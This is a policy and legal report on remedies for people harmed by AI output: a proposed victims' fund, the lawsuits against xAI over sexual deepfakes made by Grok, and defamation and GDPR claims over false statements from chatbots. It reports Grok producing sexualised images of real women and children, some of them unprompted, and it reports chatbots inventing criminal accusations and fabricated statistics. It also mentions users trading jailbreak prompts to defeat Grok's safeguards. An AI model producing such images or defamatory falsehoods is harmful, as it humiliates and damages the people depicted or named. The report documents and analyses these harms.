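A fund can weaken deterrence if it replaces lawsuits. A developer that pays the same 5 cents whether or not its tool makes nudes of strangers gains nothing by improving it. The European Parliament's idea of limited liability for contributors has this weakness. Families who accepted money from the original September 11th fund gave up the right to sue the airlines, but they were offered large sums. A $5,000 payment is too small to justify asking victims to give up their right to sue.

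The Amy, Vicky, and Andy Act avoids the trade because its payment leaves offenders liable, and a court deducts the money only to prevent double recovery. A fund could go further and take over part of the victim's claim, as the oil-spill fund does. This might strengthen deterrence against makers, who now have little to fear from lawsuits. In the Minnesota case, none of the 80 or so women whom Molly Kelley's family friend targeted had much reason to spend money suing him. A fund that had paid them all would have spent about $400,000 and could have brought one case to recover it, though only if the women had a valid claim.

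The present system may do little to deter developers. Laroia and Slaiman point out that Facebook's share price rose after the FTC announced its $5 billion settlement with the company in 2019. A flat levy would deter even less than a fine, because it wouldn't depend on conduct.

### Careful companies paying for careless ones

Flat levies also shift costs between companies. At 5 cents an image, xAI would have owed $220,000 for the 4.4 million images Grok generated during its nine-day surge. Of those, 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. If only 1% of these had led to a $5,000 award, the fund would have paid out $90 million, and companies whose tools refused such requests would have covered nearly all of it.

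Insurers deal with this by charging more to customers who cause more claims. A fund could likewise set each company's rate according to the awards traced to its tools. xAI would then have owed about $20 for each Grok image in that period, which would have given it a strong reason to restrict the tool on the first day.

To charge companies this way, the fund has to know which tool made each picture, and watermarks and provenance records often can't show that. If the fund uses watermarks to decide who pays, a developer can also lower its bill by leaving the watermark off or making it fragile. The fund could charge a higher rate to any service whose output regulators can't reliably detect, which would give companies a financial reason to comply with the marking rules in the EU and California.

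Nudify apps abroad would pay nothing under any of these rules. No one could count the images that people make on their own computers with open-weight models. The fund could charge companies for releasing such models or hosting them for download, but a charge large enough to compensate the victims might discourage the release of mostly useful models.

The remaining cost would fall on companies that had nothing to do with the pictures, as the cost of uninsured drivers falls on insured ones. Those companies could reasonably object, and public money could cover part of the cost. But the affected person has even less connection with the tool, and she now usually bears the whole cost.

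The fund can pay a victim without proof of which AI tool made the image, and needs that proof only to divide the cost among AI companies. If it covers real intimate images as well as fakes, it may not need proof that AI was involved either. AI companies would then have a fair objection to paying for harm done by hidden cameras and vengeful former partners, so some of the fund's money would need to come from taxes or from the platforms that host the images.

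## Can victims sue the company whose AI made the image?

The person who made a sexual deepfake often can't pay a judgment, but the company whose AI generated it usually can. The main test of whether victims can sue such a company is a group of lawsuits against xAI, the developer of Grok. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. By early December 2026, no American court appeared to have decided whether xAI is liable for Grok's images or ruled on a motion to dismiss, in which a company argues that the plaintiffs have no case even if everything they allege is true. Judges had decided only preliminary questions, such as where people can sue and whether they must give their names.

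### The cases so far

The last column gives the plaintiffs' allegations, which no court has tested.

| Filed in 2026 | Who is suing | What they allege |
|---|---|---|
| January | Four people, for a nationwide class | Grok's unsafe design let other people turn their photos into sexual pictures |
| January | Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children | Grok made and posted nude pictures of her, some showing her as a child |
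| March | Three victims, for a class of thousands | A man used an app running on xAI's model to turn photos of them as minors into CSAM |
| March | The City of Baltimore | X, xAI and SpaceX broke the city's consumer protection law |
| August | A survivor of childhood abuse, for a class of thousands | xAI trained Grok on images of real abuse, including hers |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon, in separate suits | The companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards |

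Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website Muslim Girl, also sued in November. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images* (2026) mentions another suit over a man accused of using Grok to make thousands of abuse images of his stepdaughter. The plaintiffs in that case also allege that xAI withheld information that would have helped the police identify him.

### The January class action

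In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The law firm Berger Montague filed the first one over Grok's deepfakes, representing the South Carolina woman whose fully clothed photo Grok altered. Its *Class Action Complaint* (2026) proposes a class of everyone in the United States whom Grok has shown in "sexualized or revealing deepfakes" without their consent. Three more plaintiffs have since joined her.

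Her lawyers make 11 claims, including defective design, negligence, invasion of privacy, defamation and use of her likeness for profit. Most of them rely on the same account of what xAI failed to do. The lawyers describe five points at which other developers try to prevent sexual fakes:

1. They filter sexual and abusive images out of the training data.
2. They hire outside testers to attack the model before release.
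3. They block requests that are likely to produce such pictures.
4. They give the model standing instructions not to make them.
5. They scan each finished picture before anybody sees it.

The lawyers allege that xAI did none of these things properly. Their best evidence concerns the standing instructions, because xAI publishes Grok's, which included a line that the model had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless instructed otherwise. For the other four, the lawyers mostly infer the failure from the pictures Grok posted. They also go too far in claiming that any one safeguard would have prevented the images. A model trained without pornography can still put a woman in a bikini, because it can learn what bikinis look like from ordinary holiday photos.

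The claims would pay very different amounts. The South Carolina woman lost about five hours of unpaid work trying to get the picture taken down, which would be worth little in court. California's likeness law offers each person at least $750, plus any profits from the use. If each of the 1.8 million sexualised images of women that Conger and colleagues estimated showed a different woman with a valid claim, the minimum payments would total $1.35 billion. The lawyers specify only "hundreds" of class members, and the minimum payments for 500 people would total $375,000.

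To win under that law, the plaintiffs must show that xAI used their likenesses to advertise or sell something. The lawyers argue that xAI let everyone make pictures for free from 24 December to 8 January, then answered further requests with a refusal and a link to a paid subscription, so the fakes worked as a free trial. But xAI did not put the woman's picture in an advertisement, and a judge may decide that a picture made for one user was the product itself, not a way of selling it.

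The lawyers also ask the court to make xAI identify the people it harmed and pay them. Being identified could matter more than the damages to people who don't know that a fake exists, since they can't use any other remedy until they find it. xAI could identify a woman fairly easily where Grok replied to her own post, because the photo came from a known account. It would be much harder if somebody uploaded a stranger's photo to Grok's private app.

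The judge must still approve the class, and xAI can argue that the class members' situations differ too much for one trial. For example, some people asked Grok to edit pictures of themselves, so the court might have to decide consent separately for each person.

### The claims of people shown as children

The March case concerns pictures made through another company's app, not Grok's public account. Lieff Cabraser, the law firm that filed it with Baehr-Jones Law, says xAI licenses its model to such apps and produces the images on its own servers. One offender, since arrested, used such an app to make sexual images and videos of the three plaintiffs. He traded them on Discord, Telegram and the file-sharing service Mega for abuse material showing other children. Because the plaintiffs' files are now in NCMEC's database, they will receive a notice whenever the files turn up in a criminal case.

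The plaintiffs in the March case are suing under Section 2255, often called Masha's Law, which gave the girls in *Doe v. Boland* $150,000 each. Boland had edited their pictures himself, but these plaintiffs have to show that xAI, and not just the man who used the app, committed one of the crimes the law lists. Those crimes generally require knowledge. The lawyers say that Grok's instructions were to assume "good intent" when a request mentioned "teenage" or "girl", and that xAI kept selling image generation after researchers had reported sexualised pictures of children. If true, this would show that xAI knew such images were likely, but a judge could still require proof that it knew about particular ones.

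The plaintiffs' other federal claim is under the Trafficking Victims Protection Act, which allows suits against companies that knowingly profit from a trafficking venture they should have known about. This claim has a lower standard of knowledge, but the plaintiffs must persuade the court that trading synthetic pictures counts as trafficking.

The plaintiff in the August case was abused before she started school, and pictures of the abuse have circulated since at least the early 2000s. CyberScoop reports that law enforcement has sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of files of them. Her lawyers allege that xAI trained Grok on this material and that Grok has generated pictures showing her. They reason that xAI uses whatever people post on X as training data, and that people have posted abuse images there. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, they also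 allege that xAI feeds Grok's own abusive output back into its training.

Some abuse images plausibly reached xAI's training data, since Amazon found matches when it scanned its own. But the presence of such images on X doesn't prove that xAI trained on hers. Her lawyers also allege that hashes of her pictures have appeared in Grok's deepfakes. A newly generated picture would normally have a new hash, so a true match would suggest that somebody had posted the original or lightly edited it. If the case goes ahead, her lawyers could ask the judge to order a comparison of xAI's training data with NCMEC's list, which would give much better evidence than anything public now.

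### Can X's terms bind someone who never accepted them?

xAI's first response to the January class action was to try to move it. Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue in northern Texas. According to KQED, xAI argued that three of the four plaintiffs had accepted this by twice clicking a "Got it" button on a notice and then continuing to use their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had not produced screenshots of the sign-up pages. One plaintiff opened his account in 2009, when the terms contained nothing that bound users to later versions.

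The fourth plaintiff, called South Carolina Roe in the filings, learned of the images after police arrested her father. Nobody alleges that she uses X. A contract ordinarily binds only the people who agreed to it. American courts make some exceptions, such as for people who claim a benefit under the contract or whose dealings are closely tied to it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has applied the second exception to clauses about where to sue. But Roe isn't asking for anything that X promised its users, and she had no dealings with the company. Her father's acceptance might give xAI a claim against him, but it would be strange if it also decided where his daughter could sue over what he did to her.

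The other plaintiffs' position is less clear, because they did agree to some terms. When xAI countersued St. Clair, she argued that the terms don't apply because she is suing over images made of her without consent, not over her own use of the platform (Fortune, 2026). That distinction makes sense morally, but companies usually write such clauses to cover any dispute connected with the service, and the photo, the request and the fake image may all have been on X.

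Courts have reached different results depending largely on what people saw:

- In June 2026, a New York judge sent St. Clair's case to Texas. She had conceded that she had seen the terms, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* (2026). In July the judge refused to delay the move while she asked an appeals court to stop it, as Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports.
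- In August, a California judge refused to move *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy case brought by a Grok user. The sign-up page mentioned the terms in small grey text at the bottom, far from the buttons people press. The judge held that he had never agreed to them.
- In September, the judge in the January class action refused to move that case or to pause it while related criminal proceedings continued, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

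*Skaggs* helps people shown in Grok images, even though the case wasn't about them. If a notice was too faint to bind a man who typed medical questions into Grok, it is hard to see how it could bind someone who never visited the page. But the notice in *Skaggs* was Grok's, and judges have enforced X's own Texas clause several times.

The location affects which precedents apply, as well as travel. In California the case falls under the Ninth Circuit's precedents, some of which favour the plaintiffs on Section 230. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that he considers X's choice of court "a form of judge shopping".

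On 30 July the same judge let the plaintiffs continue under pseudonyms because he found that their fear of harm and retaliation was reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*).

St. Clair also asked for an immediate order to stop the images while her case continued. According to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026), the New York judge refused in January but ordered the company to explain why he shouldn't grant one later.

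### Is a generated image "provided by another"?

Section 230 may be the biggest obstacle to suing an AI company in the United States. It covers only "information provided by another information content provider", such as a fake nude that a man uploads to a forum.

Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so an image can have several. For one of Grok's images on X, the woman shown supplied the photo, another user wrote the request, and xAI's model generated her body. The generated part is what harms her, and it didn't exist until xAI's computers made it, which is a strong reason to treat xAI as a provider.

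The leading case in California is a 2008 Ninth Circuit decision about Roommates.com, a site for finding shared housing. The site made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to match them, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. The court held that a site loses its protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com remained protected for what users wrote in an open-ended text box.

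xAI could compare Grok to the blank box. The user decides to put a stranger in a bikini, and the software carries out the instruction, as a photo editor would. This comparison works best when a request spells out every detail. It works badly when the model adds the sexual content itself. In August 2025 a reporter asked Grok for images of the singer Taylor Swift without asking for nudity, and Grok returned topless videos, according to Berger Montague.

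No American appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers generated content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said it doesn't, though judges give little weight to what legislators say decades afterward. The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument for pictures Grok made and posted itself. Section 230 would still protect X for copies that other people post, so victims who won against the developer would still need takedown requests.

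If a judge decided that users provide Grok's pictures, that would also weaken the cases about children. Section 230 doesn't limit federal criminal prosecutions, but courts have generally refused to extend that exception to civil suits under Masha's Law. Section 230 has a separate exception for trafficking claims, but the Ninth Circuit read it narrowly in a 2022 case against Reddit, requiring plaintiffs to show that the site itself knowingly took part in trafficking.

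### Blaming the user

xAI's main argument outside the courtroom is that the users are responsible. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, describes a statement from X's safety team after Virginia and Oregon sued. The team said that X and Grok prohibit explicit images of real people made without consent and that users deliberately got around the safeguards. xAI has also sued one user itself. Any money it won would go to the company, not to the people in the pictures.

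American courts may hold a company liable for someone else's misuse of its product if the company could have foreseen that misuse. In 1975 California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station that had offered a prize to the first listener to reach its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to win forced another driver off the road and killed him. The station argued that the teenagers had caused the crash, but the court held that their recklessness was the danger its contest created. It also rejected the station's free-speech defence.

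The Grok cases resemble this one in some ways, since Musk promoted the bikini trend and anyone could see the results. Grok accepted the request "put her in a bikini" as written, so users did not have to get around any safeguards. xAI has a better defence where users traded "jailbreak" prompts, which are worded to defeat a model's safeguards. But Virginia alleges that the companies failed to fix these tricks promptly when users shared them openly, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

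Even if xAI loses, it could save a lot of money by shifting some of the blame to the user. In a California negligence case, a defendant usually pays only its own share of the damages for distress and humiliation. If a jury awarded a woman $100,000 for distress and found xAI 30% responsible and an anonymous user 70% responsible, xAI would owe her $30,000. She would have to find the user to collect the other $70,000.

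### Does the First Amendment protect the pictures?

xAI could also argue that Grok's pictures are speech, as it has in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. A federal court there has twice refused to suspend the ban, most recently on 4 September, according to Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Those rulings let the state enforce the law while the case continues and don't decide whether it is constitutional.

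The free-speech defence is weakest for pictures of real children. The appeals court in Boland's case rejected it, and the 2026 decision protecting possession of some AI-generated abuse images applied only where no real child appeared. For adults, the highest courts of Vermont and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, partly because such images concern private matters and do serious harm. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a realistic fake nude.

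It would be harder to apply to everything in the proposed class, which includes merely "revealing" pictures. Someone might put a president in a bikini to mock him, and the Constitution strongly protects that kind of satire. A judge could limit the class to private individuals or to nudity, but that would leave out many of the people Grok showed in swimwear.

A judge might also decide that a design rule doesn't restrict speech much. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

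### Treating an image generator as a defective product

Product liability offers victims a way to sue a developer over how it built the system, without proving that it intended any particular picture. Legal scholars including Gideon Parchomovsky argued for this approach in the North Carolina Law Review in 2026. The argument depends on design defect, traceability and duty of care.

A design is defective if the whole product line is unsafe, even when every unit works as planned. California courts have two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. This test doesn't suit a nudify app or Grok, since a user who asks for a nude and gets one has received what he expected. Under the second, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was practical and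 what it would have cost. Once a victim shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater.

Berger Montague names four defects in Grok: it lacked safeguards to ensure consent, created the sexual pictures, posted them publicly, and couldn't delete its own posts when the person shown asked. The last two would be cheap to fix and have little to do with free expression. A tool that showed an edited photo only to the person who requested it would still allow abuse, but a woman wouldn't be humiliated under her own post.

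The best evidence that a safer design was practical is the sharp fall in pictures of people in minimal attire after xAI restricted Grok in January. US evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. But a judge can allow it if the company claims that a safer design wasn't feasible.

A victim must also trace the picture to the company's product. This is easy when Grok's own account posted it. In the March case, investigators apparently connected the pictures to xAI's model through the app on the offender's phone. The woman whose colleague used an unidentified nudify app would find this much harder, because the picture may carry no watermark and she can't see which model the app runs on.

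In 1980 California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in a case about DES, a drug that later caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it. The daughters couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them recover from the main manufacturers, each in proportion to its market share. This rule would suit image generators poorly. DES was the same whoever made it, but some AI developers refuse requests that others accept, so careful companies would have to pay for harm caused by careless ones, as they would under a flat levy.

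The third element is whether a developer owes a duty of care to people who aren't its customers. California settled this for physical products in 1969, when its Supreme Court let people injured by a defective car sue the manufacturer even though they had been in a different car. The court reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product or choose another one. This reasoning fits affected persons very well, since a woman can't protect herself from Grok by not using it. The January lawyers ask for a fairly narrow duty, owed to the people "whose photographs it alters".

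The type of harm is a bigger obstacle. Product liability developed to deal with physical injury and property damage, and American courts have been reluctant to award damages under it for distress or a damaged reputation alone. Judges also disagree about whether software is a product. The Florida judge treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A company could argue that a fake nude harms people only through what it expresses, in which case product liability would not cover the claim under that ruling.

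The law may also treat developers of open-weight models more leniently. A nudify app maker who strips out a model's safeguards has changed the product, and a manufacturer usually isn't liable for harm caused by a substantial change it couldn't foresee. But developers can easily foresee that people will remove safeguards from image models, since this has happened many times.

### What governments can win

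Popular AI reports that Virginia and Oregon rely mainly on what the companies told the public about safety. Virginia's examples include X's announcement in January that it had stopped Grok from undressing real people, although users could still make such images through the separate app and website. This approach largely avoids Section 230 because X's announcements are its own statements. In a 2024 case against Yolo, an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask bullies and allegedly didn't, the Ninth Circuit similarly allowed claims about that promise but rejected claims that the app's anonymity was a defective design.

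Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, restitution for consumers, and the profits connected with the violations. Oregon can seek up to $25,000 per wilful violation, and argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unfair practice. The total depends on what a court counts as one violation. At $2,500 per violation, the penalty might be $2,500 if the court counts a single misleading announcement, or $2.5 million if it counts each of a thousand altered pictures.

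These suits are an imperfect remedy for affected persons. Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* presents the case as seeking justice for the millions of Virginians with X accounts whom the company misled. South Carolina Roe had no account and read none of the company's promises. Penalties would normally go to the state, and a woman without an account might not count as a consumer entitled to restitution. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) likewise asks for civil penalties and an injunction, a court order that would make the companies change their conduct. An injunction could help a woman like Roe more than the money, since it would apply to everyone's pictures.

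A Dutch court appears to be the only one to have ordered such a change. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation against online abuse, sued X and xAI on behalf of the public. xAI argued that it couldn't stop all abuse and shouldn't pay for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). But in a courtroom demonstration on 9 March, nearly two months after xAI had tightened its safeguards, Grok could still undress people in photos without their consent.

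On 26 March the judge barred Grok and X from generating and distributing undressing images of people who live in the Netherlands, and abuse images of children there (Amsterdam District Court, 2026). X may not offer Grok on its platform while people can still use it for this. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The order protects people who have never heard of the case, and nobody had to show a judge her own picture, but it doesn't pay anyone already harmed. The €10 million limit is small for a company of SpaceX's size, so damage to its reputation may be a stronger deterrent.

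### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers defective products, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Anyone who suffers a covered injury can claim, whether or not they bought or used the product, and they don't have to prove that the company was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until that date to put it into national law.

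Several of its rules answer problems that plaintiffs face in the American cases:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the technology is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving her case, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once she has shown that it is likely.
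- The company's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because another person, such as the man who requested the picture, also contributed to the harm.
- If the developer is outside the EU, the victim may be able to claim from its importer or representative.

Under the third rule, the woman in the earlier example could recover all of her covered losses from the developer, which would then have to pursue the user. The presumption rules may also help people in the EU who can prove that a developer broke the ban on nudification apps, because a product that violates a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of injury they suffered.

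But the directive covers only some kinds of harm, and the commonest effects of a sexual deepfake fall mostly outside it.

| Effect on the person shown | Can she claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Depression or another medically recognised psychological injury | Yes, including treatment costs and lost earnings that result from it |
| Humiliation or fear without a recognised injury | No |
| Loss of privacy or control over her image | No, not by itself |
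| A job lost because an employer believed the picture | No, unless the loss follows from a recognised injury |
| Money her mother sent to someone imitating her voice | No, because this is a purely financial loss |

A woman would therefore need a diagnosed condition and proof that the picture caused it. The first requirement excludes people who cope well, and the second gives the company a reason to search her medical history for another cause. The directive also doesn't cover Grok's pictures from the winter of 2025 to 2026, because xAI had already put that version on the market. A later version could count as a new product if xAI changed it substantially.

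The directive does not cover open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who shares a modified image model for free would probably owe nothing. A company that builds a paid nudify service on that model would be liable for the whole product, including the model, but victims would still have to find the company and make it pay.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people prove claims about other kinds of harm, but dropped it in 2025. People whose only injury is distress or a loss of privacy can instead use Article 82 of the GDPR, which allows compensation for non-financial damage. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that the damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, though claimants must prove they suffered some. Awards tend to be modest, like the €7,000 the woman in the Russmedia case won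 before a higher court reversed the decision.

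## What can be done when a chatbot states something false about someone?

The lawsuits over Grok concern pictures, but a chatbot's text can also harm someone. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely said that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. But Euronews reported that the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

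Unlike a fake nude, a chatbot's false answer leaves no file or page for a host to remove. Holmen found the false story about him because he asked the chatbot about himself. Most people would learn of such an answer only when an employer or a customer acted on it. Checking for oneself isn't reliable, because a chatbot writes a new answer each time. If a false claim appeared in one out of every 200 answers, someone who asked 20 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

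### Defamation suits in the United States

Defamation is the traditional claim over a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The plaintiff must show that the defendant communicated the statement to someone other than the plaintiff and was at fault. Private individuals usually have to prove negligence, a lack of reasonable care. Public figures must prove "actual malice", which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

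*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counted nine American suits over AI-generated text by June 2026. No court appears to have awarded damages in any of them. The table lists the most important ones and a German case.

| Case | False statement | Who read it | Fault required | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host had embezzled money | One journalist | Actual malice | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
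| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state had taken legal action against a solar company over deceptive sales | Customers, some of whom cancelled | Probably negligence | No ruling on the merits |
| Starbuck v. Meta, Delaware | An activist took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | Never tested | Actual malice | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Two unnamed people and, allegedly, 2.8 million users | Actual malice | Judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 |
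| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | They ran subscription scams | People searching for one publisher's online shop | None, for an injunction | Injunction in May 2026, which Google said it would appeal |

Of the American cases, only Walters was decided on the evidence. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, he received a summary that accused Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, of embezzlement. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT was only "a private drafting tool", so giving Riehl an answer wasn't publication. The judge let the case continue in 2024 but ruled for OpenAI a year later.

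Tedone (2026) counts three independent grounds for that ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings and had the real complaint; OpenAI was not at fault; and Walters had suffered no loss. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that the judge also refused to hold developers automatically liable for every hallucination, a false statement that an AI model makes up. But the case involved one sceptical reader and no damage, so it is a poor guide to cases where people believe the falsehood.

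Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says its customers believed a false claim about it in an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts above its search results. Late in 2024, people who had cancelled contracts told the company they had read on Google that it had settled a case with Minnesota's attorney general, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The state had never sued the company, which says none of the linked pages supported the claim.

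The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) covers a suit by Wolf River, which lost a $150,000 contract when a customer backed out even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the AI's claim was false. Wolf River puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The post describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River has evidence of losses and doesn't appear to be a public figure. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court.

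Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta for defamation before he sued Google. Meta settled and hired him as an adviser, according to Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. His suit against Google concerns 22 statements produced between August and October 2025, including an accusation that he had raped a minor. Google replied that he had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and couldn't name anyone the statements had misled, according to Brittain's *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (2025).

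Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, let the case go ahead. Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, so the decision is little indication of who will win. Google's motion did not rely on Section 230.

Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from Google's own AI, whose output stated that exactly 2,843,917 people had received falsehoods about him and described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this way of proving malice. Adams called it sensational but declined to rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. The AI's output looks like weak evidence, because a system that invents criminal convictions can also invent user statistics and admissions of bias. Google's records should show whether either claim is true.

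His warnings to Google are better evidence. He complained publicly in December 2023, and a Google employee who took up his complaint later wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Two letters reached Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams accepted that ignoring them could support a finding of malice. But Starbuck must eventually prove what the particular people responsible for the output knew, and those people may never have seen the letters.

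### The Munich ruling

In January 2026, two related German publishers found that searching for their online shop together with the word for "scam" produced an AI Overview saying the suspicion was justified. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search. Google's AI had mixed the publishers up with other companies, and its main source was a law firm's warning that didn't mention them.

Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it had its own wording and structure and contained claims that weren't on any linked page. Google therefore couldn't use the legal protections for hosts and search engines. The judges added that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, since no website had made the accusations. German law doesn't require fault for an injunction, so Google's state of mind, the main issue in Starbuck's case, didn't matter.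 Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000, but the publishers received no damages. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google said it would appeal.

Four days later a Berlin court took a different view. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), it held that users understand AI search summaries as digests of other people's websites, and it declined to attribute the summaries to the search company. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so both rulings can be valid, but the legal position of AI summaries in Germany remains unsettled.

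### Does a disclaimer protect the company?

The Georgia judge gave considerable weight to ChatGPT's warnings. Adams postponed the question because she didn't know what warnings Google's users had seen. The Munich judges rejected Google's argument that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. They found nothing in the overview to suggest it was unreliable, and said the overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

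Law professor Eugene Volokh points out that someone who passes on a rumour can be liable even after admitting it may be false, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). Readers also can't tell from a general warning which sentence is wrong. If Wolf River's account is accurate, at least one customer left even after the company's head specifically denied the claim, so a small-print warning would probably not have kept them.

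### The European right to accuracy

People in Europe can also rely on the GDPR, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people have errors corrected. They don't have to show that anyone else read the statement, that the company was at fault or that they lost anything. Companies can't use the GDPR to correct false statements about themselves, so the Munich publishers couldn't rely on it.

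Max Schrems, who founded the Austrian privacy group noyb, asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI replied that this was impossible, according to Fortune (2024). noyb complained in April 2024 to the Austrian regulator, which passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed the case as pending in late 2025.

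In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, this time in Norway on behalf of Holmen. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust its model (noyb, 2025). Ireland took over this case too. noyb listed it as pending in late November 2026, with no new entry since June 2025.

Breaches can bring fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. A noyb lawyer quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* argued that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer. A taskforce of European regulators similarly concluded in May 2024 that warning ChatGPT users was helpful but didn't satisfy the accuracy rule. No regulator has yet applied that view to either complaint, so the remedy has been weaker in practice than the legal argument suggests.

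### What a company can do after a complaint

The quickest fix is to block the name. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had described as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) includes his case in a survey of such disputes. Another blocked name was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

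Blocking a person's name reliably stops a chatbot from repeating the falsehood, but it also stops the chatbot from saying anything true about them. It affects other people with the same name too. While ChatGPT blocked the name "David Mayer", anyone else called David Mayer couldn't have used it to write his CV. Anyone could also put a blocked name in a document to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

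A filter on the output can be narrower and might stop only answers that link Holmen's name with murder. But an answer in a different wording or language could get past it, and the filter would probably block accurate news about his complaint, because that news contains the same words.

With retrieval, a chatbot searches the web and bases its answer on the pages it finds. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, ChatGPT no longer produces the murder story when asked about Holmen, which noyb attributes to web search. Retrieval helps when accurate pages exist, but a private person may have none. It can also introduce errors. The Wolf River and Munich claims both came from a system that summarises search results. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, an AI summary joined the biography of an aerospace educator to that of a man with a similar name who had been convicted of seditious conspiracy.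 Quinn Emanuel traces the damage to the word "however", which linked the two biographies. The judge sent the case to private arbitration.

Retraining the model can help the most people. Deleting training data would probably not have helped Holmen, because the murder story is unlikely to have been in it. A developer could instead train the model to decline questions about people it has little information on. This would protect many people who never complain, but the model would also refuse some questions it could have answered correctly, and retraining can change unrelated answers.

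Except for a complete block on the name, these fixes are hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the false claim appears in fewer than one answer in 200, a tester would need about 600 answers without it. A new version of the model could bring the claim back, so the company would have to repeat the test for each new version.

### Should a complaint create a duty to correct?

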